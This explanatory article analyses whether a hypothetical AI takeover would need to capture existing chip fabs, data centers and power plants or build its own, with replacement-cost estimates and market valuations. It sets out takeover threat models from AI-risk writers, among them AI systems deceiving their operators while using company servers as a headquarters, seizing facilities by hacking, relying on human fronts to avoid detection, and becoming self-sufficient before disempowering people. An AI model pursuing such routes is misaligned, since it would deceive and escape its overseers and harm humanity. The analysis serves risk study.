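# Would an AI takeover have to capture existing fabs, data centers and factories, or could it build its own?

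## What is the choice between building and capturing, and why does it matter for AI takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world's decisions and resources against human wishes. AI systems are software that runs on chips, and chips need electricity, cooling, buildings and, after some years, replacement. Making and running computers and other machines requires an industrial base of mines, factories, fabs (factories that make computer chips on silicon wafers), data centers, power plants and transport. People own and operate the existing industrial base, so an AI would have to build a separate one or gain the use of theirs to survive and grow without human consent.

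Building new facilities takes money and time, and somebody may notice the construction. Capturing existing ones provides working equipment at once, but that equipment depends on workers, suppliers and repair contracts. People who fear an AI takeover and people who doubt that one could succeed both cite this contrast, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

### From quartz to a powered data center

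The steps needed to make one AI chip give an idea of how much an industrial base includes. Smelters first turn quartz or quartzite into silicon metal in electric furnaces, according to the US Geological Survey's *Silicon Statistics and Information*. China accounted for almost 80% of the world's silicon materials in 2025, according to Schnebele (2026) in *Silicon*. Only small quantities go to the chip industry. Chemical plants purify that silicon by turning it into a gas and back into a solid, until no more than one atom in 100 billion is an impurity, according to the University of Illinois' *Computer creation and supply chains*. Even specialists can fail at this stage. An American plant announced its exit at the end of 2024 because it could not reach the quality and volume its customer required (Schnebele, 2026).

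Wafer makers melt purified silicon in a crucible, insert a seed crystal and slowly grow a single large crystal, which they slice with diamond wire. Five companies in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and Korea grow the vast majority of these crystals. The crucible needs a different and much rarer quartz. The American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing* describes the deposit at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, as the purest natural quartz known. Two companies produce it there. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, found no economic substitute for high-purity quartz in most applications. Other countries have some high-purity quartz, and China announced large reserves in 2025, though early tests showed slightly lower purity.

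In the fab, machines lay thin films on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive layer, print a pattern with light, etch it and implant ions, then repeat the cycle for each layer. ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* lists these stages and ends with packaging. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only one as of 2026 whose machines can print the finest patterns at commercial scale. Each machine makes its light by firing lasers at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Going from concept to working product took more than 30 years, according to the University of Illinois text. ASML has 5,100 suppliers and over 44,000 employees, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

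Workers and machines then test the wafer, cut it into chips and enclose each chip in a protective package with connectors, as imec's *How are microchips made?* describes. AI chips need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which are both scarce. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites evidence that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon took about 90% of the world supply of each in 2025. A newcomer would have to outbid those four companies or wait years for new plants.

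The finished chip goes into a rack. NVIDIA's current model, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 graphics processors, 36 central processors and about a million components in total, according to Wccftech's *Here’s a Look at One of the World’s Most Complex AI Systems*. An earlier rack with some 600,000 components drew 120 kilowatts, according to The Next Platform, or roughly the average draw of a hundred American homes. The data center around the racks needs substations, cooling and fiber. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) notes that grids, cooling systems and permits take much longer to put in place than computers, so money alone does not determine where AI can run.

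Data centers need ongoing work after they start running. Writing in 2023 for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger put the lifespan of graphics processors at about five to seven years. Power plants need a continuing supply of fuel and spare parts. Nobody has properly counted the people who do all this work. In a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people.

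### Building, buying, co-opting, seizing

Building means putting up new mines, fabs, data centers and power plants that answer to the AI from the start. Capture means gaining the use of assets that already exist, and it takes three forms:

- **Purchase.** The owner sells, and title passes to the AI or to a person or company acting for it.
- **Co-option.** Owners and workers keep running the asset, and the AI gains the use of it through contracts, delegated authority, persuasion or deception.
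- **Seizure.** The AI takes the asset by force or without the consent of those who own and run it. Breaking into a data center's control software counts, as does sending armed robots to the gate.

Real cases would mix these. A new fab full of ASML machines looks like building, but the machines are purchased and the fab would still need ASML's engineers. A fully separate industrial base would need its own maker of lithography machines and substitutes for that maker's thousands of suppliers. Deception is a borderline case between co-option and seizure. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky imagined on his blog Cold Takes AI systems that seem hard at work for the company that runs them while they use its server farm as a headquarters. The staff in that story keep the servers running voluntarily, based on false beliefs, so it belongs under co-option.

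Owning an asset, controlling it and having the use of it are also different things. A firm that rents cloud servers has the use of them, the cloud operator controls them and can switch them off, and the operator's shareholders own them. Ownership can be worth little by itself, as it could be for a fab that owned its lithography machines but was cut off from ASML's maintenance and upgrades. ASML took in 8.2 billion euros from that service in 2025, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, about a quarter of its sales for the year. Formal authority doesn't guarantee control either. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that a state may keep its legal powers while lacking the technical capacity to verify the systems its hospitals, schools and police depend on.

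Legal ownership hardly matters for a takeover. An AI would need access to facilities that nobody could cut off, and controlling one site would not be enough to secure that. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) makes this point about companies and countries, which can control one bottleneck and still depend on others. For example, South Korea's memory producers are world leaders but still import machinery and chemicals.

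### The argument, and what each side adds to it

The case for thinking that a takeover must go through the existing economy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A takeover that lasts needs an industrial base.
2. A new industrial base costs far more than an AI could gather unnoticed.
3. An industrial base already exists.
4. Therefore any realistic route to a lasting takeover runs through the capture of the existing one.

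The third premise is plainly true, and the wear on chips and power plants supports the first well. The argument depends mostly on the second, which combines a claim about cost with a claim about secrecy. An AI that people had allowed to earn and invest openly would not need to hide its spending, and one that could start with a small plant and expand it would not need all the money at the outset. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion may not follow, because an AI might gain power first, with very little industry of its own, and then build using everyone's resources.

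Optimists about AI risk go further, arguing that existing fabs and power plants depend on people, who can refuse to run them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, trace this idea to Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. In Heninger's modern version, an AI that killed everyone would in effect be committing suicide, because it would lose the people who sustain the grid and make its chips. Much of the knowledge needed for this work is in engineers' heads and is passed on through apprenticeship, and outside organizations have found it hard to copy. An AI could try to learn the work in advance, but it would have to practice to be confident, and people would spot an AI running its own chip production far more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also try to persuade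 or enslave everyone with the right skills, but Heninger thought this would be much harder than winning over a small, selected group, because these people are so numerous and widely scattered.

This is a strong objection to sudden extinction but a weaker one to slower routes. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, pointed out that an AI's easiest path to independence probably involves keeping some humans around, possibly for generations.

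Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would cause human extinction, accept that an AI would start from human industry but do not think this would keep humans safe. On the page *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* of the book's online supplement, they guess that an AI could "productively piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had worked out a better way of making things. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed people. They support this by analogy with humans, who started with nothing on the savannah and built a technological civilization, while a superintelligence would start with far more.

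So both camps can accept the numbered argument, at least for the opening stage. They disagree about what happens during the piggybacking. Yudkowsky and Soares write of an AI that can "just take control" of industrial machines, which leaves out the service engineers and spare parts that Heninger has in mind. Heninger assumes that people with the needed skills would understand whom they were working for.

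### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) offers a way to define when human refusal would stop mattering. AI is self-sufficient if the AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Intelligence alone would not meet this definition. If people still maintained the power plants, an AI that could do that work through robots might not get enough robots into place before the grid failed. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage of the concept because she expects companies to rush to automate the supply chain once they can. She thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

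Self-sufficiency is all or nothing, but in a later post on Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, Cotra set out three thresholds for degrees of independence in any sector of the economy. *Y* is the sector's output with both humans and AI working, *A* is its output if the humans left, and *H* is its output if the AI left.

- **Adequacy:** *A* is greater than zero. The machines can produce something, however little, by themselves.
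- **Parity:** *A* is greater than *H*. Losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** *A* is greater than *Y*. Output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner only holds a strong program back.

She illustrates this with farming. Without machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. Without people, they would fall by 100%, because today's farm machinery can't run a farm alone and so hasn't reached even adequacy. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

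Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole stack of chips, fabs, fab equipment and power plants. She judges research to be very close to adequacy and expects production to follow later, once AI systems have learned the physical trades and have enough robots to do the work. Production is what matters for the choice between building and capturing. The share of output that would be lost if people stopped work, 1 − *A*/*Y*, roughly measures how much a general refusal to work would hurt an AI. It is 100% until adequacy and falls to zero on the way to supremacy. Just past adequacy, an AI could outlast a total walkout, but it might lose nearly all its new chips and power in the meantime.

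### Before a takeover and after it

An AI needs much less before a takeover than after it. Beforehand, it needs computers to run on, some protection from being switched off, and a way to overpower or sideline the people who would stop it. Karnofsky argued that a relatively modest amount of property could house a huge population of AI systems while they made money, recruited allies and developed weapons. Human allies could rent the servers and buy the land, and because the site would officially be human property, the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger. This scenario doesn't require the AI to control the quartz mines or lithography machines used to make chips.

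After a takeover, the AI needs the whole supply chain, because the chips it already has wear out. How much of that chain it must run without human help depends on what has happened to the people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over its future but may live on, even in prosperity. An AI would have to be self-sufficient before causing human extinction, or it would not survive either. Disempowerment doesn't require self-sufficiency, and Cotra herself finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep robust control while humans still did key physical tasks. Lo and Zhao find a similar split in a formal model of natural selection among AI systems. When the AI cannot recover from failures without human help, its dependence keeps the human population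 from falling to zero, but may not keep it from shrinking. Dependence on human labor therefore protects people better against extinction than against disempowerment. An AI that ruled a living population could leave the miners at Spruce Pine and the engineers at ASML in their jobs, as long as they kept working.

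## What would it cost to rebuild today's fabs, data centers and power supply?

The argument that an AI would have to capture existing industry depends on new industry costing far more than the AI could gather unnoticed. The cost depends on how much the AI needs to copy. One cluster of fabs with a large data center and a power plant would cost roughly $100 billion to $340 billion at 2026 prices. Copying all the fabs, data centers and power plants behind today's AI would cost something like $1.3 trillion to $5.5 trillion. Copying the industrial economy of the United States would cost at least $20 trillion.

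These are estimates of replacement cost, which is what it would cost to build equivalent physical assets today. Nobody publishes that figure for the AI supply chain, so it has to be estimated from company accounts, national statistics or the prices of recent projects.

### Three ways to estimate replacement cost

Company accounts record what a firm originally paid for its buildings and machines. Adjusting that sum for inflation gives a first estimate of what replacing them would cost now. Auditors check the accounts, which cover everything the company owns. The estimate is too low if the company built somewhere cheap, and too high if the books still include old machines that nobody would buy again.

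Accounts also give a smaller figure after subtracting depreciation, a yearly allowance for wear and age, but this figure is a poor guide to the cost of rebuilding. A ten-year-old etching machine may have a book value of zero and still process as many wafers as it did when new, and a builder without one would have to pay full price.

Statistical agencies such as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimate the whole economy's capital stock at current cost by adding up decades of investment, subtracting depreciation and restating the remainder in current prices. This method covers power lines and roads as well as factories, and it handles inflation more carefully than a single adjustment to one company's books. But the estimates are too coarse to separate a fab that makes AI chips from one that makes chips for washing machines. They also understate the cost of building everything new, because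 they subtract depreciation.

Analysts can also multiply a unit cost by capacity, for example the price of one fab by the number of fabs. This method uses recent prices and modern equipment, but the prices include suppliers' profits, and a project's final cost can differ from its announced budget. It also assumes that the last unit costs as much as the first. Doubling the world's stock of AI hardware within a few years would push prices up, so the method probably underestimates the cost of very large projects.

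### Chips

TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. At the end of June 2026, it held property, plant and equipment that had originally cost NT$9,985 billion, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). That is $313 billion at TSMC's (2026) exchange rate of NT$31.918 to the dollar. Machinery accounts for $229 billion of it and buildings for $47 billion. Another $32 billion had gone into unfinished equipment and buildings.

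Depreciation reduces the total from $313 billion to $135 billion, mainly because TSMC has written off 69% of the cost of its machinery. The $313 billion is the better starting point for the cost of rebuilding, because a builder would have to buy new machines, while someone who captured the fabs would get the old ones in working order.

TSMC's assets had an original cost of NT$8,010 billion at the start of 2025, so it bought about a fifth of the total in the following 18 months. If the average asset is five years old and prices have risen by 3% a year, adjusting for inflation multiplies the cost by 1.03⁵, or 1.16, and raises the estimate to $363 billion. The age and the inflation rate are assumptions, but plausible changes to them would move the estimate by only tens of billions of dollars.

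Rebuilding the AI hardware supply chain would require memory fabs as well as a second TSMC. Memory chips come mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. According to Tom's Hardware, Morgan Stanley estimated that memory makes up about 25% of the cost of one of NVIDIA's newest racks, or about $2 million. The rack's 72 graphics processors cost about $4 million.

Toolmakers are harder to price. ASML buys most of its parts from other firms, so its accounts would leave out much of the equipment needed to make a lithography machine. Doubling TSMC's figure as a rough allowance for memory makers, toolmakers and wafer makers gives about $726 billion.

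An older study offers a rough check on this. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that giving each major region a self-sufficient chip supply chain, at 2019 levels of demand, would take at least $1 trillion in upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. Their estimate covered every kind of chip and several duplicate chains, so it should exceed the cost of a single supply chain for AI chips, but it predates the AI boom and today's fab prices.

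The clearest fab prices come from Arizona, where TSMC is building a group of plants. In 2024 it planned three fabs there for just over $65 billion, or about $22 billion each (TSMC, 2024). According to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026), it added $100 billion for four more in July 2026, which is $25 billion each. The new fabs will make chips of TSMC's 2-nanometer generation or later, the most advanced it sells. TSMC has said its Arizona fabs have cleanrooms about twice the usual size, so a fab of ordinary size would cost less.

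TSMC's Arizona program began in 2020 as a $12 billion project, and the company now plans to spend $265 billion on ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives the same $265 billion total but counts 12 facilities. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) reported that TSMC's chairman announced a further $100 billion at a ceremony on December 4, 2026. But Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026) reported that the company had confirmed the total was still $265 billion, so that is the safer figure.

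Judging by Arizona prices, copying TSMC's future fabs would also cost far more than copying its present ones. Once complete, the Arizona site should hold around 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips. Dividing the site's $265 billion cost by 0.30 gives about $880 billion for all of that capacity. This is somewhat too high, because part of the Arizona money pays for two fabs that make older generations of chips.

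### Taiwan and Arizona

Estimates of the extra cost of building in Arizona differ widely. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, describe the Arizona fab as many times more expensive than Taiwanese ones. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider*, compared two hypothetical fabs with the same capacity, equipment and construction date, and found that an American wafer would cost less than 10% more.

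TSMC's accounts help explain how both could be partly right. Machinery makes up 82% of the cost of its completed plant, and buildings make up 17%. The machines come from the same few suppliers wherever the fab is built. If a building in Arizona cost four times as much as one in Taiwan and everything else cost the same, the whole fab would cost 0.17 × 4 + 0.83, or about 1.5 times as much. A gap of "many times" is therefore believable for construction but not for a complete fab.

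A fab needs at least two of ASML's most advanced lithography machines, and tariffs can also raise their price. Hutcheson calculated in April 2025 that newly announced American tariffs would increase the price of one from $500 million to $604 million.

The age of a fab can matter more than its country. A separate model from Hutcheson's firm, TechInsights, estimated that an American wafer costs more than twice as much as a Taiwanese one. Hutcheson attributed the difference to the fact that the comparison was with Fab 18 in Tainan, where TSMC had already written off much of the early cost. An old industry saying is that nobody should use a new fab to compete against a depreciated one. An AI that captured an old fab would have the same advantage, because someone else would already have paid for the machines.

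Experience lowers the cost as well. In 1996 TSMC decided to set up an earlier American fab, WaferTech, as a joint venture. Nearly every cost exceeded the estimates, according to Patel and colleagues, and the company needed four years to get the fab running normally. Even then, profit margins were 20–25% lower than on identical products made in Taiwan.

TSMC prepared better for Arizona and brought in construction firms that had built its Taiwanese fabs. By October 2024, the share of working chips in Arizona was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues caution that Taiwan had already spent more than two years refining the process, and that Arizona was making small chips, which are easier to make without defects. Permits still took about twice as long as in Taiwan. An outage at an outside gas supplier also sent impure gas into the fab and ruined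 millions of dollars' worth of wafers.

So Arizona shows what it costs to copy a fab with help from the people who run the original. An AI without TSMC's engineers and contractors would probably have an experience closer to WaferTech's, or worse.

### Data centers

Data centers are usually priced per gigawatt, a billion watts of power, which is enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) put the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. That was $30 billion for computers and $14 billion for buildings, cooling, electrical equipment, labor and land. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, also gave a lower figure of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes power for cooling and other equipment.

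The broker Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). NVIDIA had told investors $50–60 billion, which Bernstein thought was probably a figure for later generations of chips. The chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn put the cost for the current generation at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

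The estimates differ mainly in the cost of the computers. Foxconn's gigawatt contains 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32.4 billion, which leaves $14.6 billion for everything else. Bernstein divided the $5.9 million cost of an older rack into $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. The same split of the $35 billion estimate gives about $20 billion and $15 billion. The building and its power equipment therefore cost about the same in both estimates, and newer computers account for nearly all of the increase. Morgan Stanley's figures also show the price of a rack rising from about $4 million to $7.8 million in one generation. The newer racks are faster, but buyers are also paying much more for memory.

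PC Gamer points out that those rack prices are what cloud companies pay, not what NVIDIA spends. An AI with its own fabs could avoid some of the markup. NVIDIA keeps about three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit. If the same share applies to the $4 million of graphics processors in each rack, making them at cost would save about $3 million a rack, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. But the AI would then have to design the processors itself, work that NVIDIA funds from its gross profit.

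Running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, which multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. A Stanford report put the total at 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, of which the chips themselves used 11.8, according to Business Today (2026). That total is also about 2.5 times the chips' own power, so the two estimates probably share a method and are not independent.

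Both counts are a year old, and the industry is growing fast. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The research firm Gartner expected power demand from all data centers to rise from 104 gigawatts in 2025 to 132 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026). If AI accounted for all 28 gigawatts of that growth, its total would now be 58 gigawatts, which is a high estimate.

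Counting gigawatts may overstate what an AI would need, because newer chips do more work with the same power. Epoch AI estimated that the world's computing power in late 2025 was equivalent to about 15 million H100s, an older NVIDIA processor. It expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to hold the equivalent of about 5 million H100s by September 2027, at a cost of more than $100 billion. Three Fairwaters would then match the computing power of late 2025 for about $300 billion. That price is not available yet, because it depends on hardware that Microsoft is still installing. By 2027, the world's computing power will also be much larger.

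### Power plants and the grid

Electricity is usually the cheapest of the three parts, but its cost depends heavily on the kind of power plant. New gas-fired plants in the United States cost roughly $2.5 billion per gigawatt, and a modest grid connection might add half a billion. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts, or $16 billion per gigawatt. Solar panels with enough batteries to run through the night would probably cost more than gas but less than the Vogtle reactors.

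A data center's power plant has to supply more power than the servers use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies server power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others, so a gigawatt of servers needs up to 1.4 gigawatts of supply.

Buying power from the existing grid is cheaper still at the outset. In a cost model of a typical American site with a gigawatt of servers, Epoch AI assumed 71% utilization, 14% overhead and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. These figures imply an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion a year, compared with tens of billions for the computers. The price includes a share of the cost of power plants and lines that serve all customers, so a company can open a data center without building a grid. An AI that wanted a supply nobody could switch off would lose the benefit of sharing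 those costs.

### Three sizes of copy

The table applies these prices to three scopes. All gigawatt figures refer to total facility power. Data centers cost $30 billion per gigawatt in the low estimate and $60 billion, NVIDIA's figure, in the high one. Power costs $3 billion per gigawatt with gas and $16 billion with nuclear.

The low estimate for rebuilding all the chip plants behind today's AI is the original cost of TSMC's assets. Those assets also make chips for phones and cars, and the estimate assumes that this extra capacity cost about as much as the missing memory and tool plants would. The high estimate multiplies the inflation-adjusted $363 billion by 1.5 for an expensive location, then doubles the result to cover memory makers, toolmakers and wafer makers.

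The estimate for the national scope starts from the roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets in the US economy. Most of that is in housing, commercial property, shops and health care, which an AI could do without. The low estimate includes only the 40% assumed to be useful for industry. The high estimate includes everything and doubles the figure, because the existing assets are assumed to be half worn out on average and the copies would be new.

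| Scope | Part | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fab cluster, one gigawatt of computing and its power | Fabs | 3 × $21.7bn = $65bn | 10 × $26.5bn = $265bn, including packaging and research |
| | Data center | 1 × $30bn = $30bn | 1 × $60bn = $60bn |
| | Power | 1 × $3bn = $3bn | 1 × $16bn = $16bn |
| | **Total** | **$98bn** | **$341bn** |
| The whole AI chip and data-center chain | Chip plants | $313bn × 1 = $313bn | $363bn × 1.5 × 2 = $1,089bn |
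| | Data centers | 30 × $30bn = $900bn | 58 × $60bn = $3,480bn |
| | Power | 30 × $3bn = $90bn | 58 × $16bn = $928bn |
| | **Total** | **$1.3tn** | **$5.5tn** |
| A national industrial economy | **Total** | $50tn × 0.4 = **$20tn** | $50tn × 2 = **$100tn** |

The fabs in the smallest copy would be much too large for one data center. A gigawatt of NVIDIA's newest racks contains about 256,000 graphics processors (3,557 racks of 72), each with two large pieces of silicon. A wafer yields about 60 such pieces, so the processors need about 8,500 wafers if every piece works. That is less than half a month's output from the fab TSMC originally planned for Arizona, which could make 20,000 wafers a month. But a smaller fab would still need whole lithography machines, so its price would not fall in proportion to its output. Building one fab instead of three would reduce the low total to about $55 billion,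 but the AI would still have to buy its memory chips from someone else.

Even a perfect copy of American industry would depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands, because the United States imports most of its advanced chips and all of its most advanced lithography machines. A self-sufficient copy would have to include parts of several national economies.

These totals support the premise about cost, at least for an AI that pays for everything upfront. The premise about secrecy also holds up well for large data centers, which are hard to hide even if a front company conceals who will use them. Epoch AI finds them in satellite images by looking for their cooling equipment and checks the results against building permits.

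### What the totals leave out

All the figures in the table apply only if the builder can order goods from the existing economy. The $25 billion price of a fab covers finished machines, chemicals and gases, but not the factories that make them. Most of TSMC's suppliers of raw materials had not yet set up in Arizona by late 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, so the site still relied largely on Asia. An AI that had to replace those firms would have to spend much more, and more again for each further layer of suppliers it replaced.

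The totals also leave out money spent on projects that fail, like the American silicon-purifying plant. An AI entering dozens of difficult industries at once should expect to pay for some failures, even if it learned faster than people.

Decades of know-how also hardly appear on a company's balance sheet, because accounting rules treat most research and development spending as a running cost. TSMC spent $4.4 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, yet its intangible assets, such as software and licenses, had a book value of only $0.75 billion that June. Training hardly appears either. TSMC has more than 83,000 employees and runs 57 semiconductor programs at Taiwanese universities, and a rival that started with empty buildings would have to find or train a comparable workforce. If AI systems could do the work through robots, the robots would add to the cost.

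The AI would have to pay for upkeep as soon as the copy was running. Foxconn put the yearly electricity bill for a gigawatt data center at $1.3 billion and the yearly depreciation of its hardware at $7.8 billion. In Epoch AI's model, the full yearly cost of a gigawatt data center, including a share of the construction, is $7 billion if the computers last seven years and $13 billion if they last three. An AI that spent everything it had on the first set of computers would therefore lose them within a few years and be unable to afford replacements.

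Spending more also cannot remove all of the delay. Builders of the large American data centers that Epoch AI tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024. It had finished building the second by July 2026 but did not expect volume production there until 2027.

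## How does that cost compare with what the owners are worth and spend each year?

Buying the companies that own AI's fabs and data centers would cost several times as much as rebuilding their facilities. TSMC's shares and debt were worth about $1.9 trillion at the start of December 2026, while rebuilding its plants would cost roughly $363 billion. Electric utilities, by contrast, can sell for less than it would cost to replace their power plants and lines. For chips, then, building new plants would cost less than buying the owners at market price, though it may still cost more than taking over the existing plants without paying.

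### Tobin's q for three companies

The economist James Tobin compared what investors think a company is worth with what its assets would cost to replace:

*q* = (market value of shares + debt) / replacement cost of assets

The calculation includes debt because lenders helped pay for the assets and a buyer of the whole company takes on its debts. A *q* of 1 means that buying the company costs the same as replacing its assets, and a *q* above 1 means that building is cheaper. A strict calculation counts every asset, including cash and unsold goods, but the ratios below count only land, buildings and equipment because a builder would have to copy those.

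TSMC was worth NT$59.13 trillion ($1.85 trillion at June's exchange rate) when it closed at NT$2,280 a share in Taipei on December 1, 2026, according to the Taiwanese market page 鉅亨網's *台積電 2330*. It also owed NT$1.03 trillion ($32 billion) in bonds and bank loans at the end of June. Dividing the sum by the estimated replacement cost of $363 billion gives a *q* of 5.2, so the true cost would have to be about five times the estimate for building to cost as much as buying. Counting TSMC's other assets at book value lowers *q* to 3.6. Leaving those assets out but pricing the plant 50% higher for an expensive location gives 3.5.

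Microsoft, for example, is a large cloud company whose market value was just above $4 trillion in mid-October 2026, a record at the time (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft's wild ride*). The buildings and equipment it held in June 2025 had originally cost about $299 billion. Adding 15 and a half months of spending at $170 billion a year, its planned rate for 2026, gives about $520 billion. Adding $43 billion of borrowing to the market value and dividing by that cost gives a *q* of 7.8. Microsoft also rents data centers that its accounts cover only in part, but doubling the $520 billion to allow for them would still leave *q* near 4. A buyer would also be paying for Windows, Office and LinkedIn, which an AI looking for servers might not want.

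Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities, had shares worth about $84 billion at the end of 2024 and about the same amount of debt. Its power plants, lines and other equipment originally cost around $180 billion. If the average asset was ten years old and prices rose by 3% a year, replacing them would have cost $242 billion, which gives a *q* of 0.7. The combined value of its shares and debt would have had to rise by 44%, without Duke adding any equipment, for *q* to reach 1.

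| Company | Date of valuation | Shares plus debt | Cost of plant | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | December 2026 | $1,885bn | $363bn | 5.2 |
| Microsoft | October 2026 | $4,043bn | $520bn | 7.8 |
| Duke Energy | End of 2024 | $168bn | $242bn | 0.7 |

Duke's ratio is low because state regulators limit what it can charge. They normally allow a utility to earn a set return on the original cost of its assets after depreciation, so investors have little reason to pay much more than that. Power companies without regulated prices can be cheap too. In January 2025, Constellation agreed to pay about $26.6 billion, including debt, for Calpine, which had about 27 gigawatts of power plants, mostly gas-fired. That is about $1 billion per gigawatt, compared with $2.5 billion for a new gas plant. Many carmakers also trade near or below the book value of their assets, and in the scenario *AI 2027*,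 AI companies buy them for their factories.

Share prices change much faster than fabs do, so any value of *q* applies only to the date it was calculated for. TSMC was worth $1.427 trillion at the end of March 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Taipei Times' *TSMC doubles market cap, climbs to ninth in rankings* (2026). It reached $2.5 trillion on October 5, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *台积电再创新高 总市值达2.5万亿美元* (2026). By November 17 it was down to $1.89 trillion, according to 第一财经's *台积电跌超2% 总市值跌破1.9万亿美元* (2026). That fall of about $600 billion in six weeks exceeded the cost of rebuilding every TSMC plant.

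Part of that swing comes from where the shares trade. The October and November figures use the New York price of certificates that each represent five TSMC shares, and only about a fifth of the company's shares trade that way. The highest Taipei price of the past year would have valued the company at about $2.1 trillion at June's exchange rate, so New York buyers in October paid nearly a fifth more per share than that peak. The Taipei price is the more cautious choice for *q*.

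Microsoft's value has moved even more, rising by about $1.4 trillion between late June and mid-October, helped by 43% growth at Azure, its cloud business, according to Bishop. ABC News' *Why is Microsoft stock soaring?* (2026) reports that its shares rose 15% on July 30 alone. The Ukrainian outlet Delo.ua's *Microsoft встановила світовий рекорд* put that day's gain at almost $450 billion, a world record and more than it would cost to rebuild TSMC's plants. Microsoft's *q* would already have been between 5 and 6 in late June, so the swings change only how far its value exceeds the cost of replacing its assets.

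### What the extra money buys

TSMC's *Consolidated Condensed Balance Sheet* (2026) lists $110 billion in cash and securities. Subtracting that and the $363 billion of plant from the value of TSMC's shares and debt leaves about $1.4 trillion. This is the price of its know-how, customers, market power and expected profits. A builder would have to pay for some of these but could do without others.

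Know-how is the cost a builder can't avoid. TSMC spends about $9 billion a year on research and development, so ten years of it at today's rate would cost $90 billion. This estimate is crude, because a builder could waste money on failed processes or save some by learning from published work. Tripling it to $270 billion would bring the total for plant and know-how to $633 billion, still only a third of what TSMC's shares and debt are worth.

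But spending on research doesn't guarantee success. Intel spent about $16.5 billion on research and development in 2024, more than twice as much as TSMC, and still trailed it in manufacturing. The comparison is inexact because some of Intel's money went into designing chips, which TSMC leaves to its customers. Still, it shows that a builder might spend $90 billion, or even $270 billion, on ten years of research and not end up with a competitive fab. Buying TSMC might not secure its know-how either, because its engineers could resign after the sale.

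An AI making chips for its own use could more easily give up customers and profits. TSMC took in $76.1 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $25.1 billion on making what it sold, so two-thirds of its revenue was gross profit. The AI could do without most of that profit, as with NVIDIA's markup.

Investors are also paying for growth that hasn't happened yet. TSMC earned NT$98.26 a share over the latest four quarters, according to 鉅亨網, or about $80 billion in total. If it earned that much every year forever, those profits would be worth about $840 billion today ($80 billion / 0.095). This uses a discount rate of 9.5% a year, the rate TSMC used when it tested its assets for lost value in December 2025. The shares cost $1.85 trillion, so more than half of their price depends on profits growing. At a 6% discount rate, steady profits would be worth $1.3 trillion, so less of the price would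 depend on growth.

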